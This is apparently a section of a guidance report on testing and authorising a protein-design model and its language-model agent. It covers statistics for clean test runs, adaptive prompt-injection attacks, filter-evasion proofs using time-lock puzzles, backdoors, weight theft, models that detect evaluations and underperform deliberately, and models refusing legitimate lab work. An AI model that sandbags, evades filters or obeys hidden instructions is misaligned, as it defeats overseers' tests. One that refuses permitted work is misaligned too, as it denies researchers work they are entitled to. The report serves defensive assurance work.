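| The agent sends nothing without approval | Inspection | A script replaces the language model and requests every forbidden action | Refusals by the network and file system | Harm through permitted actions |
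| Hazardous designs get through in under 1% of sessions | Sample | 299 sessions, then campaigns by two outside teams | Session records with reviewers' scores | Attacks that nobody tried |
| At least 90% of stability predictions survive altered letters | Sample | 500 proteins, with 1,000 well-chosen attempts on each | Data and code that others can rerun | Better attacks, and other proteins |
| No copy of the weights has left | Indirect | Assessors search the approved machines and review all file and transfer logs | Logs from the first checkpoint onwards | A copy that left no trace in the logs |
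| The model contains no backdoor | Indirect | Assessors check its origin, run scanners and compare reference results | Signed records and test results | A trigger that nobody tried |

Testers can check the agent's permissions by replacing the language model with a script that attempts every forbidden action. A test with the real model might pass only because the model attempted none of them during the test.

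Builders have to start collecting evidence about copying early. If they switch on file logging three months after the first checkpoint, later inspections cannot cover those three months.

### What a clean run of tests supports

The calculation behind the requirement's 299 sessions works for any number. If *n* independent sessions are all clean, the highest failure rate *p* that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, comes from:

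(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which no patient had a side effect, and warns that the absence of observed side effects doesn't prove the treatment is harmless. If a biosecurity reviewer takes ten minutes to score a session, scoring the 300 sessions needed for a limit of about 1% takes 50 hours, and scoring the 3,000 needed for 0.1% takes 500 hours.

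A test that allows no failures can reject good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 sessions is ten times better than the 1% limit, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 sessions. The contract can instead specify a longer test that allows one or two failures and supports the same limit.

| Failures allowed | Sessions needed for a 1% limit | Chance that a system with a 0.1% failure rate passes |
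|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

Both sides have to choose the number of test sessions before testing starts, and the builders have to report every run. A system that fails in 1% of sessions has a 5% chance of passing the 299-session test, but if its builders may repeat the test until it passes, it will probably pass within 14 attempts. After a failure, the builders should also write new sessions, because a repair may block only the requests that exposed the fault.

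The formula assumes that the sessions are independent, and they rarely are. Testers tend to write a few templates and vary the wording, so if one version gets through, similar ones probably will too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard statistical correction. With *m* sessions from each template and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number of sessions is roughly:

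n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 300 sessions from 12 templates, with a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 300 ÷ 3.4, or about 88. The run had no failures, which then supports an upper limit of about 3.4% on the failure rate.

A report can also give the wrong rate. Kaur, who works for APIsec, a company that sells security testing, cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts got an answer worse than a standard refusal. The testers had collected five answers to each prompt, but the card didn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Users receive individual answers, so they need the rate per answer.

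The sample should also resemble real use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 queries from real users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. A model that never fails on one kind of request could still fail at any rate on another. The test prompts may be closer to real attacks than to ordinary queries, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

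Testers also want to know how often kinds of failure they haven't discovered yet will occur. A method from 1953 estimates this by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 1,000 agent sessions produce four kinds of failure once each, the next session has about a 0.4% chance of producing a new kind. With 2,000 researchers each running one session a day, about eight sessions on the first day would produce a kind of failure not seen in testing.

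*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on this probability. The limit stays valid however often developers check it, so they can keep testing until it is low enough. The basic method assumes that test inputs are independent samples from real use. An extension allows for a known difference between test inputs and real use, but nobody knows in advance which inputs an attacker will choose.

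### Attackers who adapt

All these limits describe an average over the testers' sessions, but attackers look for the exceptions. If one phrasing in 100,000 gets past the safeguard, a random test of 299 sessions has a 99.7% chance of missing it. Once someone posts that phrasing online, anyone who copies it can get past the safeguard, even though neither the model nor the safeguard has changed.

Published defences have mostly done badly against attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, many of which had looked strong because their developers tested them on fixed lists of old attacks or with automated methods that ignored how the defence worked. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study in which attacks got past all eight of the tested defences against hidden instructions.

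Adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, by an amount that varies between models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the most successful attack on each of several defences for AI agents. On one small open model, fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and adaptive ones 41.8%. On another model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The paper promotes its own defence, which creates an incentive to show that the others are weak, but the other results also show adaptive attacks succeeding more often.

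An adaptive test needs testers who know how the safeguard works, see its responses and change their approach. The contract should state how many hours and requests they get, because a report that the red team found nothing doesn't show whether they tested for an afternoon or a month. Kaur adds that a campaign of 100 requests, each based on the last answer, counts as one trial. Counting it as 100 trials greatly overstates the evidence.

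A team's failure to break a system is informative only if the team would probably have broken an unsafe one. Suppose a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, and the builders think there is a 50% chance that their system is unsafe. If the team fails to break it, that chance falls to 10%. If a second, independent team with the same success rates also fails, it falls to about 1.2%. But if the first team breaks 85% of acceptable systems instead of 10%, its failure lowers the chance only from 50% to 40%.

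The builders can estimate how good a team is at attacking safeguards by asking it to attack a copy of the model whose safeguard they have deliberately weakened, with harmless proteins standing in for hazardous ones. Kaur calls this a positive control and says that laboratories almost never report the results.

Even a skilled attacker may not notice if the test itself favours the defence. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested one guardrail against the same attack and prompts, and found that the result depended on which text the guardrail read during scoring. Its benefit was statistically significant in three of four cases with one choice of text and in none with another. The protein project's testers should therefore confirm that the filter receives exactly the input it will receive in service.

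### Vassilev's argument about guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (IEEE Security & Privacy, 2026), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues that no finite set of guardrails can resist every harmful prompt. Vassilev bases the argument on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic can prove every true statement about it.

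Vassilev's preprint (2025) assumes that the attacker works through prompts and that a policy defines which prompts are unacceptable and blocks them. It treats the guardrails as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify. In the ideal case, prompts can have any length and computing is unlimited. There are then infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text.

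The proof has five steps:

1. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement must be true for some of them.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. A simple search program could then try every unacceptable prompt with every possible proof, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
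4. The search program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write. If *n* is a million and the fixed code takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020.
5. A program of 10,020 bits has now output a prompt that supposedly no program under a million bits can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

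The mathematician Gregory Chaitin published this form of Gödel's theorem in 1974. It shows that for any checker that never accepts a false statement, there are true statements about unacceptable prompts that the checker cannot prove.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof. The unprovable truth is about the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that would output it. By Vassilev's own definition, the policy already blocks the prompts in the proof. The conclusion also has simple counterexamples, since no adversarial prompt gets past a gateway that refuses everything, or one that accepts only 500 protein sequences whose answers the builders have already checked. Anyone arguing that guardrails must fail therefore has to assume that the system stays useful for requests nobody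 has seen before.

Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, and in principle a complete list could classify every one. He points out that nobody has the resources to test them all. There are about 10³⁹⁰ possible proteins of 300 amino acids alone.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, for some models, an attacker can hide a harmful request from a filter that runs much faster than the model. The attacker puts the request in a time-lock puzzle, which can't be solved without a certain amount of computing time. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter can't distinguish it from an innocent request. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, and the models it applies to may be contrived. A filter as powerful as the model would avoid the problem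 but roughly double the computation needed for each request.

Neither proof shows how hard it is to break a particular safeguard. Test results, such as the AI Security Institute's, are better evidence of that. A contract shouldn't require a model to resist all attacks, because no builder could demonstrate that it does.

Vassilev's practical advice is sounder than his conclusion about the proof. In the announcement by NIST (2026), he recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit damage and recover quickly, so that a new attack takes more resources than attackers have. His theorem gives attackers no method for finding a new attack, so each repair can still make their work harder. Whether the repairs make it hard enough has to be measured.

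The builders can turn this advice into requirements that an assessor can check. For example, two outside teams could each spend 40 hours a quarter attacking the safeguard. The builders would have seven days to block any attack that works, and one hour to suspend the controlled version after confirming that a hazardous design got through. If finding a new attack takes the teams longer each quarter, the safeguard is probably improving.

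### Authorisation to operate

For a system at the national laboratory, a named senior federal official, the authorising official, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is, the official signs an authorisation to operate, which allows the system to run under stated conditions. Contractors manage most national laboratories, so this official usually works for DOE rather than the laboratory.

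The official relies on a security plan that lists the controls, an assessor's report on which of them work, and a plan of action with dates for fixing the rest. The official can then approve the system, approve it with conditions, or refuse. An approval may last for a fixed period, often three years, or continue as long as regular monitoring supports it.

An authorisation means that someone with the proper authority has considered the system's known weaknesses and accepted them. It doesn't certify that the system is secure, and a weakness may stay on the plan of action for a long time.

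Each authorisation also covers only what is inside its boundary. The laboratory's supercomputer is probably already authorised, so the protein model could start running there as just another program, without anyone deciding whether to authorise the model itself. The builders should ask the authorising official in writing whether the existing approval covers the model, the gateway and the agent. The same question arises when work moves between laboratories. NIST's method lets one organisation rely on another's authorisation instead of repeating the assessment, but the organisation that does so also inherits anything the original assessment left out.

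The university has an authorising official only if it runs a system on DOE's behalf. Otherwise, it should give the role to someone who can stop the service and doesn't depend on the model's success, such as its head of information security. A principal investigator whose next grant depends on the model is a poor choice.

### Independent testers

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Office of Cyber Assessments Program Plan* (2025) describes the department's independent assessors, who carry out about 15 to 18 assessments a year at DOE sites, including those run by contractors. Some assessments are unannounced. The assessors interview staff, imitate attackers and malicious insiders, and may exploit a weakness to show how much damage it could cause. DOE's cybersecurity order then requires the site to plan and report its corrections.

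These assessors could find the unlisted network route that a document review would miss. But DOE has 17 national laboratories and many other sites, so the office is unlikely to examine any given project. Its list of systems to assess includes industrial controls and software applications but doesn't mention AI models. The office also has no general authority over a university's own machines.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026) describes the consortium that supports the Genesis Mission's model teams. The consortium's safety group is developing agents that look for a model's vulnerabilities, exploit them or defend against them, and report to the team. Five teams named adversarial evaluation among their main research needs. The agents can run whenever developers change the code, so they could find faults early and cheaply. But they belong to the programme whose models they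 test, so their results can't replace an outside assessment. Testing also can't "guarantee safety and security", which one slide gives as the aim of the group's methods.

An outside red team is more independent if the builders don't control what it attacks or reports. The contract should let the team choose its methods and send its findings directly to the authorising official. The builders can check the report for errors and for details that would help an attacker, but they shouldn't be able to remove a finding.

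Government AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, focus on the most capable general models. They are unlikely to test a protein model with 7 billion parameters, but they may have tested the language model behind its agent, so the builders should look for those results before choosing a language model. DOE's Mjölnir testbed could also be an option for testing, mainly for energy models.

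### Assurance cases, and compliance without security

The authorising official may receive hundreds of pages of test results with no explanation of what they prove together. An assurance case provides that explanation. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. It also lists defeaters, which are facts that would make the argument fail.

For theft by an outsider who has one administrator's credentials, the argument could look like this:

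| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy of the weights is on an approved machine | Inventory, and a search of both builders' storage | A forgotten backup |
| No approved machine sends out more than 1 MB a day | The dummy-file test | A route that bypasses the limit |
| One administrator can't raise the limit | A failed attempt on each machine | A shared password |
| Staff notice and stop a continuing theft | An unannounced exercise | Nobody on duty at weekends |

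If the laboratory has a forgotten backup outside the limit, the other three results hardly matter, and four separate test reports wouldn't make that obvious. The structure also helps prevent overconfidence. If the official is 95% sure of each claim and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%.

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) proposes a similar template for groups of AI agents, which adds monitoring duties to the claims, evidence and defeaters. It warns that benchmark results don't transfer to a real deployment, so each project has to repeat the procedure on its own system.

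An assurance case can still be a bad argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case that covers physical danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. The protein project can guard against this by paying a separate reviewer to look for defeaters.

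Compliance checks can also miss weaknesses. A baseline can omit an important control, as the federal baselines omit two-person approval. An assessor may confirm that logs exist without asking whether anyone reads them. A project could satisfy 261 of RAND's 262 controls for SL3 and still have its model weights stolen because of the one it missed. Compliance checks are still useful for finding simple omissions at low cost, even though DOE's assessors have the motto "Strive for excellence, not compliance". The builders should do a compliance check first and then have someone attack the system.

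### Models that behave differently in a test

A test can be misleading if the system recognises it and behaves differently. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A language model could recognise a test from clues such as invented names or an empty file system. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. In that case, a clean result is weaker evidence than the formulas suggest, and running more of the same sessions doesn't make it stronger.

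This is mainly a concern for the agent. The protein model's only input is amino acid sequences, which offer little to distinguish a test from ordinary use, but a backdoor would still not show up in testing if the testers never used its trigger.

The builders can make the agent's tests more realistic by basing them on real tasks, with the researchers' permission, and running them through the normal gateway at ordinary times. They should also compare the test results with real use. Suppose the agent requests a forbidden action in 2 of 1,000 test sessions and 15 of 1,000 live ones. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 400 times. The model might be detecting the tests, or the tests might be too easy, and in either case the builders can't rely on them. Limits enforced outside the model work whether or not it detects a test, which is a good reason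 to test them with a script.

### Suppliers who won't show weights or data

The company behind the agent's language model will probably refuse to show the builders its weights and training data. The builders can then attack the model only through the company's service, and they can't check what data it was trained on or search it for a backdoor.

They can still ask for better evidence. Kaur looked at nine public safety disclosures from leading developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Without revealing secrets, a supplier can provide those numbers, the testing method, the number of answers to each prompt and the instructions that accompanied the model. For anything more sensitive, the supplier could let an independent assessor inspect the model under a confidentiality agreement and report only the conclusions.

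The contract should also fix the model version, require notice before any change, and allow the builders' red team to attack the service. Without that permission, testing could break the supplier's terms of use. The builders can run a small set of reference questions every day to catch unannounced changes.

If the supplier refuses all of this, the builders should assume that the model will sometimes follow a hidden instruction, and give the agent only permissions they could tolerate an attacker having. They could instead use an open model, whose weights they can inspect, if it resists hidden instructions well enough.

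### Which changes need new tests

A test result applies only to the system that the testers examined. *Institutional Red-Teaming* would require a new certification after any change to the resources, the model, its prompt or the rules it works under.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| More training, or compression of the weights | Safeguard sessions, altered inputs and reference proteins |
| A new filter | Safeguard sessions, and the rate of false refusals |
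| A new tool or permission for the agent | The permissions script, and hidden instructions |
| A new language model, or new instructions for it | Hidden instructions, and a sample of normal tasks |
| New software libraries, drivers or chips | Reference proteins, and memory protection |
| A new site, backup or network route | The dummy-file transfer |
| A new group of users, or a higher quota | Account checks, and the number of attempts an attacker would get |
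| A newly published attack | That attack, on every model it could affect |

Even an improved model needs new tests. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that one minor release cut the success rate of an automated attack on child-safety rules from 10.17% to 5.49%, while robustness in other respects got worse. An average over all types of harm could have hidden these differences. Some of the apparent gain in robustness came from a model more often declining to engage, which could mean that it would refuse more legitimate work in a laboratory.

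Repairs need testing as well, because a fix can leave another way round, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in.

If every small update required 500 hours of review, the builders would probably put off updates, including security fixes. They could run the automatic checks after every change, the 299 sessions after any change to a model or filter, and the outside campaigns once a quarter and before each major release. They could deploy an urgent fix immediately, provided they run the tests within a week.

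### When nobody can verify a requirement

Some doubts will remain after all this testing, and the builders can deal with them in three ways.

The builders can narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. They can show that the protein model's file matches the one they trained, that they know where each dataset came from, and that the model gives the expected answers for 1,000 reference proteins, but nobody can show that it has no backdoor. Likewise, "no copy of the weights has ever left" could become "no copy has left by a monitored route since logging began". The narrower claim should replace the broad one everywhere, including in the summary that funders read.

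The builders can restrict how the model is used so that an undetected fault does less harm. If a backdoor might make the model overrate some enzymes, they should require a laboratory measurement before any expensive decision that depends on its predictions. If the safeguard for the controlled version has passed only 299 sessions, they could admit ten researchers instead of 50 until the outside teams have finished.

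Alternatively, a named person can accept the risk. The record should describe the possible harm, the missing evidence, the reason for going ahead and the date the acceptance expires. For example, the authorising official might accept an uninspected language model for six months because the agent that uses it can't reach unpublished data.

The person who signs needs the authority to accept the risk in question. A principal investigator can accept the risk of losing months of work to a false prediction, because most of the loss would fall on the project. A hazardous design could hurt people outside the project, so that decision belongs to DOE, with advice from biosecurity experts. If no official with that authority is willing to sign, the controlled version should stay offline.
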